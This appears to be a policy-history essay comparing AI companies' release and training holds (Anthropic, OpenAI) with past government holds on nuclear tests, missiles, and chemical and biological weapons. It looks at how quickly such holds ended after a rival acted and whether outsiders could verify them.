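Some models stayed unreleased, or became harder to use, for reasons other than safety. In August Anthropic described a model, which it called only Model 2, that it had no plans to release outside the company. Employees used it heavily for coding and generating data. According to Axios, it was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic may have decided that the gain did not justify a launch, or preferred to keep the model for its own research. Without a statement that danger was the reason, Model 2 should not count as a safety hold.

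GPT-6.1 Astra belongs with the safety holds because OpenAI's November statement refers explicitly to safety standards. The reason for the hold was also unclear at first, since the remark by OpenAI's head of safety systems that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" could have meant that it performed poorly.

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after its release, according to the title of Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Anthropic did not choose that restriction, so it was not a hold, and lifting it would not count as a restart. The same would apply if a government ordered a company to stop training. A rival's release might lead the company to lobby against the order, but the company could not end the delay on its own.

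### What the companies say they gave up

Both companies say their holds set them back. OpenAI wrote in November that its new requirements slowed its releases but gave it more confidence to proceed. In an essay, Amodei referred to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. None of these statements gives a financial figure.

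Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, or about a quarter of a six-month one. With Gan's illustrative figures, a six-week delay lowers a company's odds against a given rival by about 10 per cent, and a four-month delay, like the one Amodei claims for Mythos, lowers them by about a quarter.

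These estimates assume that the next model arrives late by the full length of the delay. The actual setback may be shorter, because Anthropic can continue post-training its existing models and the staff it moved to security may save time later. But each week of delay may now mean more lost progress than it used to. UNN reports that METR found Anthropic's models to be improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If so, the company could lose as much progress in six weeks as it previously would have in nearly twelve.

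Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and its value reached $2 trillion that day before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. Shareholders who bought at the higher price have reason to want new models soon. UNN attributes the short 14-day wait to this kind of pressure, since Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

### Whether outsiders can verify a hold

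A company can announce a pause that it would have taken anyway. Another commenter on LessWrong, Archimedes, asked whether this had happened in November. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining new models and needed its computers for post-training, in which case the "delay" would be an ordinary part of its schedule. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they don't know when Anthropic would have started the next run if it had no safety concerns.

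Critics also point out that the companies have kept selling and improving their products. Axios wrote in August that "neither is stopping". Anthropic kept updating its Mythos and Fable models during the autumn, although by the end of November it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Without a published definition of "new frontier model", the company can decide which updates the pause covers.

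Calvin went further in October, criticizing Anthropic's computing orders (worth $500 billion, according to 凤凰网), its secret chip-design team, its use of Claude for 26 per cent of internal research and development, and its quiet changes to its safety promises. He thought Anthropic's employees would have condemned OpenAI for the same conduct. A company buying this much computing power can accept a few months' delay on one model if it expects to lead with the next. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better. He also listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially, including the Mythos delay, but the list did not answer Calvin's complaint about the company's overall direction.

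Others suspected the motive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions several readings of Amodei's September essay. One, which Alberto does not adopt, is that the essay was a marketing ploy before the share listing. That explanation fits the November announcement less well, because Anthropic disclosed the delay 11 days after the listing, when it had already sold the shares. News of a delayed product would not normally help the share price either.

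The main reply to the sceptics is that a lie would be risky. Jacob Young, answering Archimedes, argued that secretly racing ahead after such a public statement would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. A third commenter, Afterimage, thought Anthropic would not throw away its reputation to gain a few weeks, except perhaps in the last months before superintelligence, when the gain would be largest. Employees could readily expose a secret training run, which would occupy many people and a great deal of computing power, but they would find it harder to show that a real delay had a motive other than the stated one. Events that summer also showed how little outsiders learn without a disclosure, since Anthropic's pause became known only when the company announced it.

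Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos was easier to check than the case for any of the training pauses, because its partners could try the model themselves, whereas nobody outside a company can examine a training run that has not taken place. In April, Mowshowitz acknowledged in *Claude Mythos* that he was taking Anthropic's word for the danger. He argued that false claims would quickly have backfired, since Anthropic had publicly identified numerous software flaws and was working with some of the world's largest technology and security companies. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* also found the company's case credible.

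Evidence that a danger is real does not show why a company waited. Mowshowitz concluded in December that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that are not obvious from outside. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. An evaluator with enough access could confirm in January whether pretraining had begun and whether the security work was complete. To establish that the run would otherwise have started in November, it would also need Anthropic's internal schedule from before the decision.

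## Nuclear weapons and missiles after a rival's test

Governments have held back weapons for much longer than AI companies have held back models, and many of the documents in which officials argued about ending those holds are now public. This section covers the hydrogen bomb, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, Pakistan's tests in 1998 and an American missile test in 2019. Once a government was free to go ahead, it needed between ten days and almost three years, depending mostly on how much work it had kept up during the hold.

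### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb and ended the American monopoly. Edward Teller and other American physicists wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. Existing bombs released energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The Super would use a fission bomb to ignite a much larger fusion reaction between light atoms. Herbert York, a physicist who took part in the project, recounts the debate in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975). Scientists had worked on the theory for seven years, but at low priority and with no practical result, so the United States had been holding the weapon back without having decided to.

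At the end of the war, most atomic scientists expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to test an atomic bomb, and it took four years and six weeks. According to York, the test still surprised nearly everyone in government, because they had forgotten the estimates or never heard them. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, told President Truman in a memorandum that it had begun reviewing its whole programme after the explosion (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*).

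The commission asked its panel of outside scientists, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to start a crash programme. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October under their chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and none would endorse one. Their main objection was moral. Designers could make the bomb more powerful by adding cheap fuel, so its size was limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry. Nobody could confine such an explosion to a military target, and the majority warned that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide".

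The majority also answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build the bomb anyway. They said that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could retaliate against a Super about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would succeed within a decade, though it did so in six years. They also thought the world would be better off without a demonstration that such a weapon was feasible.

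The scientists thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. But they warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. This left little room for compromise, because the government could not settle the question by research alone.

The committee advised holding back the Super but continuing some related work. It recommended producing more fissionable material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also strongly supported research on boosting, in which a small amount of fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient. This research would have let the United States continue to learn about fusion.

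Its members disagreed about whether the United States should commit unconditionally to not developing the weapon. Six, including Oppenheimer, thought it should. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States would probably detect another country's preparations for a test even without inspections, and would still have its atomic bombs if someone broke the pledge.

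Supporters of the Super were more worried about not having it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote on 23 November that Soviet possession of the weapon without American possession "would be intolerable", and that the United States had to find out whether it was feasible. Two days later Lewis Strauss (1949), one of the five atomic energy commissioners, advised in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* against unilaterally giving up any weapon that an enemy could be expected to have. Other supporters argued that the Super was morally no different from any other weapon, and that forgoing it would make the United States a second-class power.

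The two sides were partly answering different questions. The committee asked what the Super would add to an arsenal that could already devastate Soviet cities, and concluded it would add little. The Joint Chiefs asked what would happen if only the Soviet Union had one. Neither side knew what Soviet leaders intended. The New York Review of Books finds no evidence that Soviet leaders hesitated, and York writes that both countries started high-priority programmes at about the same time.

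Three of the commissioners advised Truman against the hydrogen bomb, while Strauss and Gordon Dean supported it, according to Time's *THE ATOM*. On 31 January 1950, Truman said in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) that he had directed the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. His public wording made the restart sound routine, which was easier because the government had never announced a hold.

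In August 1950, Los Alamos, the main weapons laboratory, reported that it was "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible (*Status of the Thermonuclear Program*, 1950). The laboratory was short of staff and waiting for faster computers. In the spring of 1951, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way for a small fission explosion to ignite a fusion explosion of almost any size. On 1 November 1952, 33 months after Truman's statement, the United States tested a device called Mike. It released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), roughly 1,000 times as much as the first atomic bombs.

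### Would waiting have cost much?

York later asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. He assumes that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs. It did test a 500-kiloton fission bomb in November 1952, as a backup for the Super. The Soviet Union's first bomb to use fusion, tested in August 1953, was probably less powerful. York argues that the Soviet test would have alerted the United States and set off a crash programme, which would have had better computers than in 1950 and experimental data from the boosting research.

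In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union tests a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it actually did, and the United States does so between September 1955 and April 1956. York considers a gap of a few months unimportant, because a country typically needs several years to get from a successful prototype to many weapons, and the United States had more production capacity.

He thinks the Soviet Union would more probably have been delayed until 1957 or 1958, because it would not have known that Mike had worked. Research published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) suggests that Mike's fallout may also have revealed the central idea to the Soviet Union, that the fusion fuel had to be strongly compressed. British scientists learned the key to the design from the debris of the Soviet test in 1955. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, another senior scientist, had urged the secretary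 of state to delay Mike, and Oppenheimer later said they had expected the Soviet Union to get a lot of information from it. The United States may have shortened its own lead by ending its hold first.

York also thinks a delay might have left time for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to agree on limits before either country had the weapon. He gives this much less than an even chance, but considers the possible benefit large enough to justify a small risk.

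York's argument benefits from hindsight. In January 1950 nobody knew that the Soviet Union would test a weaker device first and so give more than two years' warning. If the Soviet Union had gone straight to a megaton bomb, the United States would have been about 33 months behind at the pace it actually achieved, or somewhat less with the computers of the mid-1950s. The United States would still have had atomic bombs for retaliation, so York's claim that waiting would not have endangered national security is still fairly convincing. He retold the history in his book *The Advisors* (York, 1976), using interviews and declassified documents.

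A government can also use a rival's test as an occasion to announce a test it has already planned. On 23 November 1955, Strauss (1955), by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to Eisenhower about that week's Soviet test. He suggested announcing an American test series, already scheduled for the following May, about a week after news of the Soviet test became known. He thought people who wanted to end testing would be less likely to object then. The timing would have made the announcement look like a response to the Soviet Union, although the plan was older.

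### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on both Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, to end the moratorium. From the beginning, Strauss and senior Pentagon officials believed that the United States needed tests to stay ahead, while Eisenhower thought that stopping would improve the country's reputation abroad.

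The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. American intelligence had learned of the announcement in advance, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and the White House replied within about two hours. On 31 August, in the *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council* (1961), it called the decision "a form of atomic blackmail" and expressed confidence in the existing American stockpile. Kennedy and the British government proposed an immediate halt to testing. On 5 September, after the Soviet negotiator answered by reading out his government's earlier statement, Kennedy ordered laboratory and underground tests without fallout. The first underground test followed on 15 September.

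The Soviet tests clearly determined when the United States resumed testing, but it might have resumed anyway. Kennedy was already considering this, and the State Department's *August 1961*, a list of documents from that month, includes a memorandum of 18 August on a possible announcement of renewed testing. The Soviet Union spared Kennedy the blame for ending the moratorium by testing first.

The United States could test underground within ten days of Kennedy's order because it had weapons to test and a site in Nevada that it had used before the moratorium. Staff there had also been told on 1 September, four days before the order, to prepare. Some Los Alamos teams heard before the other agencies at the site, so they got vehicles, radios and telephones before everyone else needed them.

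The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. The tests required a place where the fallout would be acceptable, as well as ships, aircraft and instruments to measure the explosions. On 9 October 1961 the deputy secretary of defence was still asking Kennedy to approve a comprehensive programme, according to the State Department's *October 1961*. The next day Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to Kennedy about the technical aspects of testing in Nevada, at Eniwetok in the Pacific, and from the air. Kennedy announced the resumption on 2 March 1962, 54 days before the first test. The delay was therefore partly political, but the first test would have come later if the military and the laboratories had waited for his announcement to prepare.

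The Soviet Union must have done most of its preparation during the moratorium, because it started a large series of tests two days after its announcement. By the end of October it had exploded a bomb that American officials estimated at 50 megatons. In *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), approved on 7 September, American analysts suggested that it might want to check that weapons it had stockpiled without testing worked. They had also noticed that it had shown no interest in a test ban since early spring. The United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) lists technical reasons for resuming tests, the most urgent of which was probably to develop defences against missiles.

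American analysts drew these inferences within days of the restart, and they could not rule out secret Soviet tests during the moratorium. But the pressure they describe is still plausible. When a weapons laboratory keeps designing but cannot test, it accumulates ideas that its designers want to try, so the case for ending the moratorium grows every year, even if the rival does nothing.

### Readiness as part of the hold

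In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. To win over the military and the Senate, the Kennedy administration promised to continue underground tests, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve the detection of foreign tests. The readiness programme made the treaty easier to accept because the United States would not have to start from nothing if the Soviet Union broke it.

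The United States also stopped underground tests in 1992. A law passed that year bans them after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes it. The Washington Times (2025) found this wording in a defence bill that December and presented it as a new authorisation to resume testing.

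The law works like a competitor clause without conditions. A nuclear test of any size by any foreign country lifts the ban, and the president does not have to show that an American test would do little harm. Under the law's wording, India's tests in May 1998 lifted the ban, but the United States has not conducted a nuclear explosion in the 28 years since.

The United States has had little reason to resume nuclear testing. It carried out 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992, and it now maintains its weapons with computer simulations and subcritical experiments, which do not produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. In 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the programme, said there were "no technical reasons" to test. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that Russia and China have more to gain because they have tested less and have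 weaker computational tools. A general return to testing would help them catch up, and Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports broad agreement on this among the specialists he consulted. A hold that every country observes therefore helps the leading country keep its advantage.

Since 1993, the official goal has been readiness to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision. Present policy assumes the test would use a weapon from the existing stockpile and limited measuring equipment. A 2012 National Academies study found that complying with environmental, health and safety rules would take longer than restoring equipment. The president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency. A Pentagon official quoted in Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada* thought a test with minimal measurements would take only months, and a fully instrumented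 one longer.

These estimates are hard to check. The NNSA has not funded test readiness as a separate programme since the 2010 financial year and relies on its other work to keep staff and skills available. The United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments by 2024. These experiments use much of the workforce that a full nuclear test would need, but by now few of those people can have taken part in one.

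### The directive of October 2025

In October 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War (the Pentagon) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that the Department of Energy does the testing, and that some people took the order to mean tests of missiles and other delivery systems rather than nuclear explosions. Later statements from the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant. President Putin replied that Russia would respond in kind if others tested.

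In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, alleged that China had conducted a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tons. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that he suggested this testing had motivated Trump's directive. He said China had used decoupling, in which a country explodes a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves.

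China called the claims "outright lies" and accused the United States of inventing excuses to restart its own tests, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). The international organisation that monitors nuclear tests detected nothing consistent with one on the day of the alleged test. But its system reliably detects only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it could have missed a smaller one. Jeffrey Lewis also found no sign of an explosion in public seismic data.

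Several months later, the United States had still not resumed explosive testing. In a memorandum of 11 February, the NNSA told staff to carry out the president's directive, but Arms Control Today's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* reports that the administration had not explained how. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) says the Wall Street Journal reported in September on confidential talks with China about its arsenal and suspected tests.

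On 30 September the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to learn how to detect decoupled tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegations against China. The agency stressed that the explosion was not nuclear, according to Newsbomb's *ΗΠΑ*. After the experiment, Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that Washington had still not clearly said whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

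The evidence that a rival's test prompted the directive is weaker here than in 1961, when the Soviet Union announced its tests and other countries detected them. The United States made its specific allegation public more than three months after the directive. The allegation concerned an event five years earlier that outside monitors could not confirm. American officials may have had secret evidence before the directive, but without seeing it, outsiders cannot tell whether suspicion of China led to the directive or was used to justify it afterwards.

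### Pakistan's tests and the end of the INF Treaty

Pakistan's response to India's 1998 nuclear tests shows how quickly a government can act when almost everything is ready. India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May. Pakistan had pursued nuclear weapons since the 1970s but had never tested one. The United States urged Pakistan not to respond, but it carried out its first tests on 28 May, 17 days after India's tests of 11 May.

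Pakistan had developed its bomb long before those 17 days. It had enriched uranium for years, tried out bomb designs without a nuclear explosion, and dug test tunnels in the mountains of Balochistan. It still needed a political decision and time to move the devices and instruments into place. India's tests made the decision much easier at home, where a government that did nothing would have looked weak. They also meant that Pakistan would not be blamed for going first.

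The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It prohibited producing and flight-testing them but allowed research. The United States accused Russia of deploying a missile that broke the treaty, and in late 2017 it announced research on a ground-launched missile of its own. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. On 18 August, the United States tested a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk, a cruise missile its navy had used for decades.

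The 16-day interval is little evidence of how long the United States would have needed without that research. The Russian missile prompted the U.S. response, which began well over a year before the treaty ended. The United States had complied with the treaty by stopping short of the prohibited step, and it could take that step soon after the treaty ended.

### What preparation does to a hold

The shortest intervals come from cases in which a government already had the hardware, the site and the people.

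| Restart | Time needed | What was already in place |
|---|---|---|
| First full hydrogen bomb test, 1952 | 33 months from Truman's statement | Theory, but no workable design |
| American underground test, 1961 | 10 days from Kennedy's order | Weapons, a site and staff who had been told to prepare |
| American atmospheric tests, 1962 | 54 days from Kennedy's announcement | Weapons and months of preparation |
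| Pakistan's first tests, 1998 | 17 days from India's first test | Enriched uranium, bomb designs and tunnels |
| American missile test, 2019 | 16 days from the end of the treaty | An existing missile and research the treaty allowed |
| American underground test today | 24 to 36 months, by official estimate | Weapons and laboratories, but no full test since 1992 |

The intervals start from different events, so the table gives only a rough comparison. In the last row, the United States expects to need at least 70 times as long to test a weapon underground as it needed in 1961, even though it understands its weapons far better now. It has gone more than 30 years without a nuclear test, compared with less than three in 1961, and safety rules are much stricter.

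A government that wants to be able to restart testing quickly has to keep working during the hold, and its rival can see some of that work. The Congressional Research Service notes American concern that China may be preparing to operate its Lop Nur test site year-round. China has also dug new tunnels there, and Russia has modernised its own facilities. The United States carries out subcritical experiments in tunnels in Nevada and plans to increase them to three a year by the end of the decade. Each country can describe its own activity as maintenance but has reason to suspect the others of preparing to test.

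Such suspicions are hard to settle because the equipment often has more than one use. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee recommended building reactors that could make plutonium, materials for radiological weapons, or tritium for the Super. The majority wanted the commission and its contractors to understand that the reactors were not a step towards the Super, but a foreign government could not have confirmed this by seeing the reactors. The chemical explosion of September 2026 raised a similar problem, because an experiment to detect other countries' secret tests also gives its organisers practice with a large explosion in a tunnel.

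The United States fired the Tomahawk in the test from a Mark 41 launcher, the type it had installed at a missile defence base in Romania. Russia had complained for years that such a base could launch cruise missiles in breach of the treaty. The United States had replied that the launchers in Romania lacked the necessary software and other equipment. That may well have been true, but the test made it harder to believe.

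Giving up preparation has risks too. If one side can resume in days and the other needs two or three years, the first can gain a long lead by breaking the hold, and the second may abandon it early for fear of this. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts better when each side quickly sees what the other is doing. For restraint to last in nuclear testing, each side must also be able to respond reasonably soon. The readiness promises of 1963 assured the United States that it could, but they also kept part of the American weapons programme permanently prepared for the treaty to fail.

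Governments can reduce the mistrust by agreeing on which work is allowed. The INF Treaty banned flight tests and production of the missiles it covered but allowed research, which is harder for other countries to observe. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but is not yet in force, bans nuclear explosions without defining them. American officials understand it to forbid any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, while Lewis thinks that Russia and China may consider very small ones permissible. A country could therefore carry out what it regards as legitimate preparation, and a rival could take it as proof that the hold is over.

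## Chemical weapons, biological weapons and gene editing

In 1969 the United States stopped making chemical and biological weapons. It resumed making chemical weapons in 1987 but never went back to biological ones, although the Soviet Union had large programmes in both. The two cases share a country, a rival and a starting date, so they can be compared more closely than the nuclear cases can. An older example, from the First World War, shows how quickly a long-standing objection to a weapon can disappear once an enemy uses it.

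### Poison gas in 1915

In 1812 Thomas Cochrane, a British naval officer, proposed using the poisonous smoke of burning sulphur to drive defenders out of coastal forts. The government shelved the idea. A committee reviewed it in 1846, judged it incompatible with civilised warfare and recommended keeping it secret. Ministers considered it again during the Crimean War but did not use it. In 1914 Cochrane's grandson offered the plan to the government, and the navy adopted only the part about smoke screens.

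Germany released poison gas at Ypres on 22 April 1915. The next day the British commander in France, Sir John French, asked London for the means to reply in kind. On 18 May Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, told the House of Lords that British troops had to be protected by the use of similar methods. Britain first used gas at Loos on 25 September, 156 days after the German attack.

Britain's restart is one of those most clearly linked to a rival. It followed the German attack, which Kitchener gave as the reason, and Britain had met no condition of its own that would explain the change. Both countries had accepted agreements at The Hague that restricted poisonous weapons, and Britain treated the German breach as freeing it to respond.

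The old plan seems to have contributed little. Britain had no trained units, no stock of gas and little industrial capacity to produce it, and at Loos the wind carried some of the gas back over British soldiers. The idea had survived for a century, but Britain had done none of the preparation that later let Pakistan test a nuclear weapon in 17 days.

### What Nixon stopped

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological warfare and promised that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued the same day, defined the purpose of the chemical programme as deterring other countries from using such weapons and allowing retaliation if they did. It limited the biological programme to defensive research, including whatever study of offensive methods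 the defences required.

*691117 National Security Decision Memo* (1969), apparently an earlier draft of the signed memorandum, orders a halt to chemical weapons production that the signed version omits. The draft leaves the president to decide whether to produce binary weapons once research has shown that they are feasible. A binary weapon keeps two less dangerous chemicals apart until it is fired, which makes it safer to store and move. The draft has no similar provision for biological weapons. If the draft reflects what officials were thinking, they expected from the start to reconsider the halt to chemical weapons production.

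The United States stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969. The Heritage Foundation's 1986 paper *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal* says the United States had hoped the Soviet Union would stop too. The foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted production to resume.

Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because they were unpopular and partly because his advisers saw little value in them. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) says the administration wanted to answer growing public criticism, which the Vietnam War had intensified. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons were highly risky and of limited use. The president's scientific advisers had also recommended renouncing them and destroying the stocks.

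### The chemical restart

Congress made it difficult to resume production. The U.S. Code's *Lethal binary chemical munitions* barred funds for producing binary weapons unless the president certified that they were essential to the national interest. President Reagan did so in February 1982. His letter cited the world situation and the lack of a verifiable ban, without mentioning the Soviet Union, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. to resume production of chemical weapons*. But his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote in his annual report that the Soviets were "clearly ready and able to deploy chemical weapons". Hansard (1982) records that the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told Parliament the Americans had made clear they were responding to a "massive" Soviet capability and to Soviet resistance to inspections.

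The United States still produced no new chemical weapons for almost six years. The Los Angeles Times' *New Push On by Pentagon to Win Nerve Gas Approval* reports that Congress rejected the plan three years in a row. Congress then asked for a bipartisan commission, which heard from more than 75 people and concluded that the existing stockpile was not an effective means of retaliation. Reagan (1985) cited this finding when he asked for funding in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Final Report of the Chemical Warfare Review Commission*. Congress agreed that year but attached three conditions. Reagan (1986) certified the following July that the NATO allies had adopted the weapons as a planning goal and that he had consulted them on the deployment plan. In October 1987 he sent Congress the last certification needed for final assembly, and production began in December.

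The main public justification for the American restart was the Soviet stockpile, but this does not explain the timing, because the Soviet Union had possessed chemical weapons throughout the American halt. In April 1987, eight months before the restart, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country had stopped making them. American officials could not verify this, though the CIA's *Soviet Chemical Warfare Agent Production Program* had already estimated that Soviet factories were making only a few hundred tons a year, far below their capacity. The United States was therefore responding more to the weapons the Soviet Union had accumulated over decades, and to the ageing of its own, than to any new Soviet action.

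*Chemical Warfare* (1983), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that most claims about chemical warfare, on both deterrence and military readiness, had no empirical basis.

Supporters argued that a restart would help negotiations. AUSA's *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser*, published by an association that represents the army, said that 17 years without production had given the Soviet Union little reason to give up its advantage. Soviet commanders expected a restart to hurt negotiations, and General Vladimir Pikalov, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets See New U.S. Chemical Arms as Threat*, said that the plans could "torpedo" the talks. In June 1990, however, the two presidents agreed to stop production and reduce their stocks to 5,000 tons each. It is hard to credit the new weapons with this agreement, because the Soviet Union had accepted the principle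 of compulsory inspections in August 1987, before the United States had assembled any. The prospect of production may have had some effect, but Soviet policy was changing in many other areas at the same time.

The restart was short. A month after the 1990 agreement, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled tests of one type of binary weapon and withdrew a request for about $140 million to produce two types, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. GAO reported in September 1990 that the Pentagon still wanted to keep the production lines on standby. A chronology from the Federation of American Scientists gives the government's 1996 count of the stockpile as 680 tons of binary components and 30,599 tons of older chemical agents, which means that about six years of political effort had added roughly 2 per cent.

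### Why the biological programme stayed closed

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 while expanding its biological weapons programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on the weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military sites. An anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious. They learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989.

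The American and British ambassadors responded by delivering a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990 about the Soviet breach of the treaty, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). Soviet officials continued to deny everything. After long negotiations, Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. The United States still did not restart its own programme, and eight days after the protest President George Bush signed a law that made it illegal to develop or possess biological weapons.

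The two programmes differed in several ways that might explain why only one resumed.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military purpose after 1969 | Deterrence and retaliation | None, apart from research on defence |
| Treaties in the 1980s | A ban on use, but none on production or stockpiling | A ban on development, production and stockpiling |
| What the United States had kept | A large stockpile and research on binary weapons | Defensive research and a small stock that the CIA kept against orders |
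| Domestic politics | The administration and the army pressed for a restart against resistance in Congress | Nobody with comparable influence campaigned for one |
| Intelligence about the Soviet programme | A large stockpile, of disputed size | Little reliable information before 1989 |

Poor intelligence is the easiest explanation to test because American intelligence later improved. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quotes their view that American information was "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only slightly better in the 1980s. This could explain why the United States did not react earlier, but not why its programme stayed closed after Pasechnik's disclosures.

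The years after 1989 are also a weak test because the Cold War was ending and, by July 1990, the United States was closing its chemical weapons production lines too. It probably would not have restarted any weapons programme. The early 1980s are a better test. Officials already suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the biological treaty, relations were poor, and the Reagan administration fought Congress year after year for chemical weapons but made no similar effort for biological ones.

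Domestic politics explains the long delay in resuming chemical weapons production better than it explains why the biological programme never resumed. Chemical weapons were unpopular enough for Congress to block them repeatedly, but production resumed because an administration and an army thought they needed the weapons. Surviving facilities also explain less than one might expect, because the United States planned new munitions and had to pay for new production lines. Surviving organisations may have mattered more. Smart, in *History of Chemical and Biological Warfare*, heads his section on the army's Chemical Corps in the 1970s "the near end" and the next one "the return". The corps survived to argue for a weapon, while the biological programme's remaining staff worked only on defence.

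Military usefulness fits the evidence best. Nixon's advisers had concluded before any treaty existed that the United States could do without biological weapons even if other countries had them. A Soviet biological arsenal therefore did not create a need for an American one, whereas American policy called for chemical weapons because others might use theirs. The treaty strengthened this difference, because restarting the biological programme would have required the United States to withdraw from the convention or break it, and the American protest in Moscow would have lost its force. But the effects of military usefulness and the treaty are hard to separate, since governments found it easier to ban a weapon that many of them considered of little use.

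The Soviet case shows that halting a programme can fail to reassure a rival. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, the United States ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret biological programme. They call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never stopped. The CIA's secret stock, which came to light in 1975, probably reinforced that belief. Soviet leaders may have thought they were keeping up with a programme that no longer existed, although Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons.

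### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists had edited human embryos in laboratories before, but they had generally refused to start pregnancies with them because an error could harm the child and pass to later generations.

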